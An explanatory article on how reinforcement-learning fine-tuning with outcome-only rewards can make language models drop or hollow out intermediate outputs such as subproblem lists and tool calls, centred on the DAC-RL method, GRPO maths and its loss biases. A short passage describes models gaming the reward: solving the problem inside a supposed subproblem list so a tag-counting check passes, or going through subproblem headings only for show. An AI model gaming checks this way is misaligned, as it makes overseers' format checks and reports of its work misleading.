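# Collapse of intermediate outputs in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and the constraints that prevent it

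## Intermediate outputs and how reinforcement learning trains them

Some systems built on large language models need the model to produce a useful intermediate output before it answers, such as a list of subproblems, a plan or a request to an outside tool. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, the intermediate output may collapse during training, meaning that the model stops producing it or keeps producing it without useful content.

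*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in a model trained to solve competition mathematics in two steps. The first prompt tells the model to break a problem into more than three subproblems without solving it. The second gives the model this list and asks for the solution. One training problem asks for a + b + c, where a, b and c are positive numbers with 5/a = b + c, 10/b = c + a and 13/c = a + b. A useful list would roughly be to rewrite the equations, simplify them with a substitution, solve for the new variables, recover a, b and c, and add them up. Without a required minimum number of subproblems, the model drifted during training towards lists with no useful subproblems, and it solved the problem directly in the second step. The paper mentions this in one sentence and gives no curve or count,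 so it is hard to say how fast it happened.

### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates an output by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the text. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that samples responses to a prompt from the policy, scores each response's quality with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more probable. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, including everything the model wrote or did along the way.

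In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one and giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. The alternative is to score the steps as well, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls process supervision, but this requires a second model to grade individual steps. Much of the appeal of outcome rewards is that they don't need this second model.

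Reward can only act on outputs that the policy samples. Clay and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which the model had to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates and received a reward only if the whole quotation appeared. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start and learned the task after 40 training steps without improvement. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem, but an outcome reward gives none. By the same logic, an outcome reward alone will have trouble restoring a list of subproblems once the model has stopped writing one.

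Training also changes behaviour that nobody set out to train. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, both to keep the writing fluent and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. The penalty applies to drift in general and does not specifically protect any one behaviour.

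### Advantage and GRPO

The model has nothing to learn from a correct answer to a problem it always solves, but a correct answer to one it usually fails is worth reinforcing. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger change.

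Some algorithms train a separate network, a critic, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares them with one another. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, so their average is also 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the convention used for the standard deviation. The other common convention divides the sum of squares by three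 instead of four, which gives advantages of about ±0.87.

As a side effect, the division gives a rare success more weight than a common one. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four rewards are equal, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the comparison.

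With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the first and fourth rollouts above are the correct ones, and the first opens with a careful plan while the fourth has none. Every token in both rollouts gets an advantage of +1, so the plan's tokens get the same credit as the final answer's, whether or not the plan helped.

### Measuring success with one attempt and with many

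Researchers usually report two figures for a trained model. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, as given in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). For a problem that a model solves one time in ten, pass@32 is about 97%.

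In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed success rate into that expression gives a biased estimate. They draw n samples instead, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. For the four rollouts above, n is 4 and c is 2. Only one of the six possible pairs consists of two wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6. The naive expression gives 3/4.

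Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is about 97%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@32 falls to 50%. *DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning had not raised pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their trained versions and found no reasoning path in the trained models that the base models lacked. It also found that the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families, using a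 method that adds guidance from a teacher on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

### What an intermediate output is for

An intermediate output is text or an action that the model produces before its final answer and that the training setup relies on. Much of the scratch work models write doesn't qualify, because nothing else depends on it. Plans and lists of subproblems do qualify. Tool calls are the main example of an action. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) studies a vision model that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. Messages also count, even when one model writes both sides of the conversation. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a system in which a planning role and a reasoning role take turns, using the same parameters but different instructions.

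A tool call can give the model evidence it did not have in usable form, such as a crop that shows a small object clearly. Lists and plans add no outside information, but one way they can help is by widening the search. Two different lists of subproblems push the model towards two different approaches, whereas repeated direct attempts may keep trying the same one. Liang and colleagues tested this with a fixed budget of 1,024 solutions per problem, varying the number of lists and the number of solutions per list. Shifting the budget towards more lists, with fewer solutions for each, consistently improved on 1,024 independent direct attempts. Once their system has the lists, it can also sample solutions in parallel, although the model works through the subproblems in order within each solution.

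A later stage of training may also depend on the intermediate output. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) first train a "decomposer" to split questions into sub-questions. They then use it to annotate a whole training set, and train a second model with those sub-questions as hints. If the decomposer collapsed, the second model would train on useless hints, and its reward curve might not reveal the cause. People may also want to read a plan before a model acts on it, or check afterwards how the model reached an answer, even where the plan doesn't improve accuracy.

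### The forms of collapse

Collapse is the loss, during training, of an intermediate output or of its useful content. Researchers have reported it in several forms:

- The output disappears. In Kim and colleagues' experiment the tool-use ratio, which is the share of rollouts with at least one tool call, stood at around 20% early in training and near 2% by step 80.
- It shrinks. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the share of solutions that explicitly worked through the listed subproblems one by one was 72.1% before reinforcement learning and 42.6% after it.
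- It becomes empty. Zhang and colleagues found the reasoning role sending blank messages, or copying and summarising what the planning role had just written.
- It becomes repetitive. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning varies in wording but follows the same template whatever the problem.
- It leaks the answer. An early version of Liang and colleagues' model, asked only to list subproblems for adding 53.463 to 12.9873 and rounding, did the sum under "subproblem 1" and gave the final result under "subproblem 5".

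Counting can detect an output that disappears or shrinks, but it is much less useful against the other forms of collapse. The leaked solution came as five correctly tagged "subproblems", so a program that only counted tags would have passed it.

Collapse in this sense can occur even as a model improves. Kim and colleagues' model became more accurate while it stopped using its tool. In the experiment where explicit subproblem answers fell to 42.6%, average pass@1 on four competition benchmarks rose from 40.7% to 51.3%.

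### Entropy collapse and model collapse

The literature uses the word "collapse" for two other things. One concerns the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy during training, to a very low level, after which the model fails to explore new lines of reasoning. This can happen early. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Some decline is normal, since a policy that has found what works should put more probability on it. *Long-MDR* (2026) reserves the term "premature entropy collapse" for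 a sharp drop while the reward is still below the level the model could eventually reach.

Entropy collapse affects the whole policy, and an intermediate output can fade without it. When Kim and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept the rollouts diverse, tool use still declined. Wang and colleagues explain how reasoning can go stale at high entropy by splitting its variety into two parts:

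H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs. H(Z | X) is the variety among several attempts at the same input, which is what the usual entropy monitors track. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A model that writes the same boilerplate in many wordings for every problem has a high H(Z | X) and an I(X; Z) near zero, so an entropy monitor does not detect the failure. The scheme also includes the reverse case, in which a model writes nearly the same reasoning each time it meets a given problem, so entropy is low, but the reasoning still closely fits that problem.

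"Model collapse" is a less closely related problem, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) as a decline over generations of models, each trained on data that earlier ones produced. Rare kinds of content vanish first, and eventually the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. Model collapse is easy to confuse with the collapse of intermediate outputs because reinforcement learning also trains a model on model-generated text, in this case its own rollouts. But Shumailov et al. attribute the decline to errors that build up as each generation copies a finite sample of the last, with no reward involved. An intermediate output can collapse within a single training run, in which a reward determines which rollouts become more likely.

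## A model that stopped decomposing problems, and the three constraints added to its reward

Liang and colleagues call their two-step method DAC-RL, short for divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning. Their main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Alibaba model already trained heavily to solve problems step by step in a single response. This style, called chain of thought, is the baseline.

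### One training step

The policy lists subproblems in the division stage, then solves them and then the original problem in the conquering stage. It uses the same parameters in both stages, and only the prompt differs.

The division prompt calls for a list of subproblems "that, if solved, would naturally lead to the solution", each between numbered tags, with no explanations or answers. The policy generates four such lists for every training problem.

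A program then pastes each list into the conquering prompt, next to the original problem. Under this prompt, the model must work through the subproblems in order, combine the results, and give the final answer once, in a box that the grading program can find. It must not box its answers to subproblems, presumably so that the grader doesn't pick up the wrong number. The model writes eight solutions for each list, for a total of 32 per problem.

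The solutions earn a plain outcome reward. The lists need a separate division reward, partly because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, and the eight solutions written for one list share a prompt that no other list has. The conquering half of the training can therefore teach the policy to use a given list better, but it can't teach the policy which lists are better.

### What happened without a minimum

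The division reward set no minimum number of subproblems, so the lists collapsed, as described earlier. The conquering step became ordinary chain-of-thought solving with a longer prompt, and the search lost the variety that different lists provide.

Liang and colleagues report this in a single sentence, with no training curve, which is weak evidence for something that shaped their whole reward. They also don't compare different minimums, so it's unclear whether a minimum of two would have been enough, or whether the other parts of the reward could have kept the lists from collapsing without any minimum.

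Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) later measured a drift of this kind in *DecompRL*, in programming instead of mathematics. They trained one copy of a model to break a programming task into functions, each with a name, inputs and a short description. Another copy wrote the code for each function separately. They trained the decomposing copy first, with the other one frozen, and it learned to use fewer functions as training went on.

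That drift works against the method, which relies on recombining different versions of functions. With eight versions of each of six functions, the system can assemble 8^6, or 262,144, different programs from 48 pieces of generated code. With two functions it can assemble only 64, and with one it is just solving the problem directly. Decugis and colleagues also compared models that did about equally well when allowed ten decompositions per problem. The ones that produced larger decompositions improved faster as the allowance rose to 100. Still, the decompositions shrank without fully collapsing, and the share of problems solved went up while they shrank. The experiment makes Liang and colleagues' report more believable but doesn't confirm it, since the tasks, rewards and training schedules all differ.

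### The division reward, case by case

The reward that Liang and colleagues settled on combines three constraints, and a list either passes all of them or fails:

- A format constraint: a program must be able to parse the list, using the numbered tags.
- A quantity constraint: the list must contain at least three subproblems. This is slightly looser than the prompt, which asks for more than three.
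- A helpfulness constraint: at least one of the eight solutions written for the list must be correct. This applies only if at least one of the four lists for that problem led to a correct solution.

Suppose the policy writes these four lists for one problem (the numbers are invented):

| List | Can be parsed | Subproblems | Correct solutions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | unclear | 0 of 8 | 0 |
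| B | yes | 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| C | yes | 5 | 1 of 8 | 1 |
| D | yes | 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

List B fails because it is too short, even though every solution written for it was correct. List C passes with only one correct solution. Its advantage is about +1.73, and the other three lists get about −0.58 each, so training pushes the policy towards lists like C and away from lists like B. The quantity constraint is meant to penalize cases like B, where the list is nearly empty and the model solves the problem anyway, because a policy that was starting to drop the lists would produce many of them.

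If none of the four lists had led to a correct solution, C and D would both earn 1, while A and B would still earn 0. This exception lets the policy at least learn to keep writing lists of the right shape when a problem is still too hard for it. Without it, all four lists would earn 0, and the policy would learn nothing about division from that problem.

The paper's text describes a "negative reward" for failing lists, but its formula appears to give them 0. Under GRPO this makes no difference if the reward has only two possible values. Rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The difference would matter in an algorithm that uses the rewards without rescaling them.

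The helpfulness constraint is deliberately weak. A list gets no more reward when all eight of its solutions are correct than when only one is, because an earlier version that rewarded average accuracy had led the policy to solve the problem inside the list. As a result, unhelpful lists can often pass. If the model solves a problem directly 30% of the time, a list of three useless subproblems still has a 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight independent attempts. At a direct success rate of 5%, it passes about a third of the time through its own solutions, and it also passes whenever the other lists fail too. The constraint therefore matters mainly for problems that the model can rarely solve directly but can solve with a good list. For other problems, the reward mostly enforces the list's format and number of subproblems.

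The released code makes the helpfulness test optional. Liang and colleagues list three settings for the division reward on their code page. "Format", the default, rewards a valid subproblem structure, "any_accuracy" is described as stricter, and "average_accuracy" gives a graded score. They don't state which setting produced the published results. Anyone reproducing those results would need to check this before training, because the default, as described, doesn't test whether a list of subproblems helps. Another option, "stop_divide", trains the policy only on conquering. A run with this option would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to write better lists and how much from learning to use them.

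### How much the method gained

The comparison uses four sets of competition problems. Two are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The others are Beyond-AIME, a harder set from ByteDance, and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32, in percent.

| Problem set | Untrained, chain of thought | Untrained, divide and conquer | Trained, chain of thought | Trained, divide and conquer |
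|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.6 / 90.0 | 59.6 / 90.0 | 45.9 / 85.8 | 63.9 / 87.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.7 / 76.7 | 43.2 / 73.3 | 52.1 / 77.4 | 54.2 / 78.8 |
| Beyond-AIME | 32.1 / 65.0 | 29.6 / 61.0 | 30.4 / 58.1 | 34.6 / 67.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30.3 / 56.7 | 28.2 / 63.3 | 21.8 / 54.4 | 31.9 / 66.6 |
| Average | 42.7 / 72.1 | 40.2 / 71.9 | 37.5 / 69.0 | 46.1 / 75.3 |

("Untrained" means before this round of reinforcement learning.)

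In the main result, DAC-RL beat chain-of-thought training by 8.6 points at pass@1 and 6.3 at pass@32. However, chain-of-thought training lowered the model's average pass@1 by 5.2 points, from 42.7% to 37.5%, while DAC-RL finished only 3.4 points above the untrained model's chain-of-thought score. So about 60% of the 8.6-point margin comes from the decline under chain-of-thought training. The most extreme case is AIME 2024, where DAC-RL's improvement on the untrained model accounts for 1.3 points of the 18-point margin.

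It is fairer to judge the method against its own starting point. Before training, the model's pass@1 was 2.5 points lower when it divided problems up than when it used plain chain of thought. Training raised the divide-and-conquer score from 40.2% to 46.1%, so the model did learn to work in two stages, and the procedure went from lowering its score to raising it.

It is odd for ordinary training to do this much damage, and another experiment suggests that it doesn't have to. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO on the same training problems, DAPO-Math-17k, raised the pass@1 of a model listed as Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 64.4% to 69.4% on AIME 2024 and from 47.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2025. The starting scores are within two points of those in the table, so this may well be the same model. If it is, ordinary training in that experiment beat DAC-RL's main result on both exams.

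My best guess at the cause would be room to write.

The *Rebellious Student* runs allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while the default limit in the DAC-RL code is 8,192. A model that reasons at length can hit the limit before it states an answer, and it then scores 0 even if its reasoning was good. Divide-and-conquer solutions tend to be shorter than chain-of-thought solutions. Liang and colleagues show one problem where the two took 3,328 and 5,072 tokens, respectively, and they note that fewer divide-and-conquer rollouts hit the limit. This may explain part of the method's advantage.

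In the harder setting that Liang and colleagues label "Deep", DAC-RL's lead over chain-of-thought training shrinks to 1.4 points at pass@1 and is 4.7 points at pass@32. The pass@1 lead could easily come from chance differences between training runs. The pass@32 lead is more substantial, and an advantage should appear there if different lists lead to different approaches. The policy's entropy also stayed higher under DAC-RL than under chain-of-thought training in this setting, which fits that explanation.

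Another experiment had the policy first attempt every problem with chain of thought, then used DAC-RL only on those where fewer than 25% of attempts succeeded. Liang and colleagues report that this mixture improved even the model's chain-of-thought scores by more than 10%, while training on chain of thought alone brought no further gain. Using divide and conquer on all the problems still gave better divide-and-conquer results than the mixture.

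These results compare the complete method with chain-of-thought training. They don't include a version without the three constraints, so they can't show how much accuracy the model would have lost if its lists had collapsed.

### Lemma 2.1 and its assumptions

DAC-RL never checks the answers to the subproblems. Liang and colleagues defend this with a short proof, Lemma 2.1, that rewarding correct final answers also favours correct subproblem solutions. Let S_i be 1 if the solution to subproblem i is correct and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the final answer is correct. The lemma states that

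P(S_i = 1 | C = 1) ≥ P(S_i = 1)

A subproblem is at least as likely to be solved correctly in rollouts that earn a reward as in rollouts generally.

The main assumption is monotonicity. Solving one more subproblem correctly, with the results on the others held fixed, never lowers the chance of a correct final answer, and for at least one subproblem it raises that chance. The proof also assumes that the policy controls how often the subproblem solutions are correct.

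Suppose there is a single subproblem, which the model solves half the time. It reaches the right final answer 80% of the time when it solves the subproblem and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so half of all rollouts end correctly and are rewarded. Rollouts with both a correct subproblem solution and a correct final answer make up 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the total. So 80% of the rewarded rollouts have a correct subproblem solution, compared with 50% of all rollouts, and reinforcing them should make correct subproblem solutions more common.

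Now suppose that the model ignores the subproblem and works out the final answer separately, succeeding 60% of the time whether or not its subproblem solution is correct. The strict part of the assumption fails, because getting the subproblem right no longer raises the chance of success. Half of the rewarded rollouts have a correct subproblem solution, the same share as in the whole set, so the reward carries no information about the subproblem. This is what happens in a collapsed system. The lemma can't rule out collapse, because it assumes that the model is still using its subproblems.

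Training can also move the model from one situation to the other. The proof assumes a fixed link between the subproblems and the final answer, but the same policy that solves the subproblems also determines how their solutions are used. Starting from the 80% and 20% above, suppose the model learns to solve the problem directly with 70% success, while its success on the subproblem falls from 50% to 30%. Final accuracy still rises from 50% to 70%.

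The proof has a further gap even when the model does use its subproblems. Monotonicity compares cases in which everything else is equal, but in real rollouts success on one subproblem may come with failure on another. For example, a model with limited space may solve only one of two subproblems in each rollout, choosing each half the time. If solving only the first gives a 20% chance of a correct answer and solving only the second gives 80%, then the first is solved in only 20% of the rewarded rollouts, compared with 50% of all rollouts. Monotonicity can hold here, yet the lemma's conclusion is false for the first subproblem. The proof would work with an extra assumption, such as that successes on different subproblems are independent.

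How much trained models depend on their subproblems is an empirical question, and one of Liang and colleagues' examples fits the lemma poorly. It is a full conquering solution to the problem with 5/a = b + c, which they print to show how the method cuts redundant reasoning. Subproblem 1 is only to rewrite the equations, but the model solves the whole problem under that heading. It then writes "Wait - this seems to directly solve the problem" and goes through the remaining headings anyway. Under subproblem 2, which is to make a substitution, it discusses whether the equations have a geometric meaning, and under subproblem 4 it writes that the work is already done. The model had the final answer before it reached subproblem 2, so finding that answer did not depend on solving the later subproblems correctly.

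## Why rewarding only the final answer can remove an intermediate output

Under an outcome reward, a list of subproblems or a tool call earns credit only through the final answers that follow it. A short calculation shows how strongly this reward discourages an output that slightly lowers accuracy. It also shows why a harmless output can disappear and why a lost output may not return.

### The pressure on an intermediate output

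Let z stand for the intermediate output, including the case where the model writes nothing. For a given problem, π(z) is the probability that the policy produces z, and V(z) is the success rate of rollouts that continue from z. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

J = Σ π(z) V(z), summed over every possible z

In the simplest case the model either decomposes the problem, with probability p, or answers directly:

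J = p V_decompose + (1 − p) V_direct

Training doesn't adjust p itself. The network computes scores and converts them into probabilities, and for a choice between two options the score that matters is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A small rise in the logit raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient, which is the rate at which the expected reward changes with the logit, is therefore

p(1 − p)(V_decompose − V_direct)

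On average, each training step moves the logit in the direction of this gradient. Suppose a model decomposes the problem 80% of the time, and succeeds on 50% of those attempts and 52% of the attempts where it answers directly. The gradient is then 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.52) = −0.0032, so training makes decomposing slightly less likely.

The push is too weak to show up reliably in a single batch. With 2,048 rollouts on problems of similar difficulty, the measured gap between the two success rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so decomposing would appear to have the higher success rate in roughly one batch in four. Over hundreds of steps, though, these errors tend to cancel, leaving the two-point gap.

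A penalty for drifting from the starting model can halt the decline partway. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives where a strategy's probability settles under such a penalty, and in the two-way example its result amounts to

final logit = starting logit + (V_decompose − V_direct) / penalty weight

The starting logit is 1.39. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the logit falls by 2, and the model then decomposes about 35% of the time. With a weight of 0.001, the logit falls by 20, and the model almost never decomposes.

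Some training recipes omit this penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops it, arguing that its purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness. That is a reasonable argument about the accuracy of the reward, but the penalty also slows the loss of behaviors that the reward doesn't measure.

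### Equal values and rare outputs

If decomposing and answering directly succeed equally often, the gradient is zero for every p. Sampling noise still moves the logit, because the decomposing rollouts in a batch may do better or worse than the others by chance. Nothing corrects these changes, so p drifts. Once p is close to zero, it tends to stay there, because the policy then samples few decomposing rollouts that could raise it again.

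*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, simulates a similar case. A policy chooses among three actions, two with equal rewards and one with a lower reward. When the two higher-reward actions started out equally likely, different runs settled on different ones. Outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps.

If one of two equally good actions starts out more likely, the gap between their probabilities grows even without sampling noise. The update to an action's score is its probability times its advantage, so when two actions have the same advantage, the more common one gets the larger update. Suppose a model answers directly in 60% of rollouts, decomposes the problem in 20%, and writes something garbled that always fails in the remaining 20%. Answering directly and decomposing each succeed half the time. The average reward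 is then 0.4 and both have an advantage of 0.1, but the score for answering directly rises by 0.06 (times the step size) and the score for decomposing by only 0.02.

A rare output can become rarer even when it is the best option. For example, a model might decompose the problem in 2% of rollouts and succeed in 60% of those, answer directly in 70% and succeed in half of those, and fail in the other 28%. Decomposing has the larger advantage, 0.238 against 0.138, yet its score rises by only about 0.005, while the score for direct answers rises by about 0.097. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the share of decomposing rollouts falls at first. In the exact version of Geodesic's model, training always ends up favoring the best action, but a real training run may stop long before that. Geodesic also warns that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. Unlike the toy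 model, a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one can change its choice on another.

A lost output rarely returns because the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p does. The derivative of p with respect to the logit contains the same factor, so p changes at a rate proportional to the square of p(1 − p). *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has the same squared factor in its formula. For the same gap in success rates, p changes about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

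Suppose the model has since become good at using decompositions, so that they would now bring it to 60% instead of 52%. If it decomposes in 1% of rollouts and GRPO samples eight rollouts per problem, about 92% of the groups contain no decomposing rollout, and comparing rollouts within those groups can't reveal the improvement.

Soubki and colleagues describe the general rule with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In this equation, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between a response having the trait and becoming more probable in the update. They simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, and rewarded a hidden quality that was correlated with a visible trait. The trait spread when it went with higher quality and declined when it went with lower quality, although the reward did not depend directly on the trait. A trait that no response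 showed could not spread or decline. If a model stops producing an intermediate output early, while it is still bad at using it, the output can therefore stay absent even after it would have become useful.

### Why the intermediate output may lower the success rate

The analysis so far treats V_decompose as fixed, but training changes it too. The full gradient of J also has a term that improves each way of continuing in proportion to how often the policy samples it. A model that decomposes in 10% of rollouts gets nine times as much practice at solving problems directly as at solving them by decomposition. If decomposition earns less reward early in training, the policy samples it less often and improves at it more slowly, so the gap in reward can widen.

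That disadvantage often comes from earlier training. Most released models have already been trained extensively to solve problems in one go. Liang and colleagues tested a range of them and found that most did worse when told to divide the problem up first. The gap was extreme for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, whose average pass@1 on the four competition sets was 5.6% with chain of thought and 0.4% with divide and conquer. If a model had these success rates and used each method half the time, the gradient on decomposing would be −0.013, four times the one in the first example.

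Tool use can also lower accuracy at first. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use a code interpreter, without training it to, cut its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6% to 20.2%. The 1.5B version's accuracy fell from 21.0% to 5.5%.

These low starting values are a poor guide to how useful the output could become with training. When Liang and colleagues trained the 7B model separately on each method, it reached 10.4% with divide and conquer and 8.2% with chain of thought. Separate training forced the policy to keep using divide and conquer. If the policy had been free to choose from the start, the gradient would have pushed it towards chain of thought well before divide and conquer became the better method.

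Extra steps also give the model more chances to fail. If an answer depends on five subproblems and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. A tool call also has to be in the right format, and its code has to finish within a time limit. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, about one call in five failed to execute under ReTool, an existing training method used as a baseline.

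A cap on length can either discourage or favor an intermediate output. If the plan and the solution share a limit of 8,192 tokens, adding a 400-token plan to a correct 7,900-token solution cuts the solution off before it finishes. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the list doesn't count toward the solution's limit, and the cap probably helped decomposition because its solutions are shorter.

The second stage, which receives the intermediate output, may not have learned to use it. If it solves the problem the same way whatever the list of subproblems contains, V(z) is the same for a careful list and an empty one, so the outcome reward does not favor the careful one. The second stage can learn to use good lists only if it receives some, and the first stage gets a signal to write them only once the second stage uses them. If neither skill is present at the start, an outcome reward alone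 may never produce either.

### Biases in the loss

The gradient above weights each rollout only by its reward. The loss functions used in practice, the quantities that training minimises, apply further weights.

Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. It therefore reinforces each token of a correct 500-token answer twice as strongly as each token of a correct 1,000-token answer, and penalises the tokens of wrong answers in the same ratio. Liu and colleagues conclude that this favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. They found the same division in several open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO builds on.

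Which effect is stronger depends on how often the model is right. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training only on correct samples favours shorter responses, while training only on wrong ones favours longer responses. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the two effects roughly balance in a GRPO step, but in GSPO, a variant that discards far more tokens from each update, the correct samples come to dominate and responses get shorter. An intermediate output that lengthens the response would therefore be at greater risk of removal under GSPO.

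Zhang and colleagues found a similar weight in multi-turn GRPO, the algorithm behind the system in which a planning role and a reasoning role take turns. It divides a rollout's contribution by its number of turns, T, so that long conversations don't dominate the update. Let Z_t be the push that a rollout would exert on turn t without this division, and g_t = Z_t / T the push it actually exerts. Their theorem compares two continuations of the same conversation, a short one and a long one, that earn the same reward. It states that

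if ‖Z_t(long)‖ / ‖Z_t(short)‖ < T_long / T_short, then ‖g_t(short)‖ > ‖g_t(long)‖

where the double bars denote the size of the push, ignoring its direction. The proof is one line, since the ratio of the final pushes is T_long / T_short divided by the ratio on the left.

If a two-turn and a four-turn rollout diverge at some turn and both are correct, with an advantage of +1 and equal Z_t, the short one gets a weight of +1/2 at that turn and the long one gets +1/4. Training therefore reinforces the choice that led to the short conversation twice as strongly. Both rollouts get the same total weight over all their turns, but the effect on the number of turns depends on the weight at the turn where they diverge.

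Zhang and colleagues say that this also holds when both advantages are negative, because "the shorter one is penalized less". Their formula gives the opposite result. With advantages of −1, the short rollout gets −1/2 and the long one −1/4, so training pushes the model away from the short rollout twice as hard. The theorem is correct, but it only concerns the size of the push, and a larger push with a negative sign is a larger penalty. Liu and colleagues' analysis of token counts correctly finds that long wrong responses are penalized less than short ones.

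The error matters because the two cases can cancel. Suppose every rollout is either short or long, with a fixed number of turns for each type, and a share p of them is short. Averaging over correct and wrong rollouts, and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the net push towards the short type is

p(1 − p)(V_short − V_long) × [(1 − p)/T_short + p/T_long]

The bracket is always positive, so dividing by the number of turns changes how fast the policy moves but can't reverse its direction. If both types succeed equally often, the reward doesn't move the policy toward either one.

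A bias towards few turns appears when other rollouts do worse than both the short and the long ones. Suppose 40% of rollouts are short and 40% are long, both types succeed half the time, and the remaining 20% always fail. The average reward is 0.4, so both types have an average advantage of 0.1. After the division, this becomes 0.05 for the short type and 0.025 for the long type, so training favours the short type. If the remaining 20% always succeeded instead, both types would be below average and training would favour the long type over the short one. The first situation seems more typical of early training, when many rollouts fail. Zhang and colleagues' explanation can therefore work, but under narrower conditions than they state.

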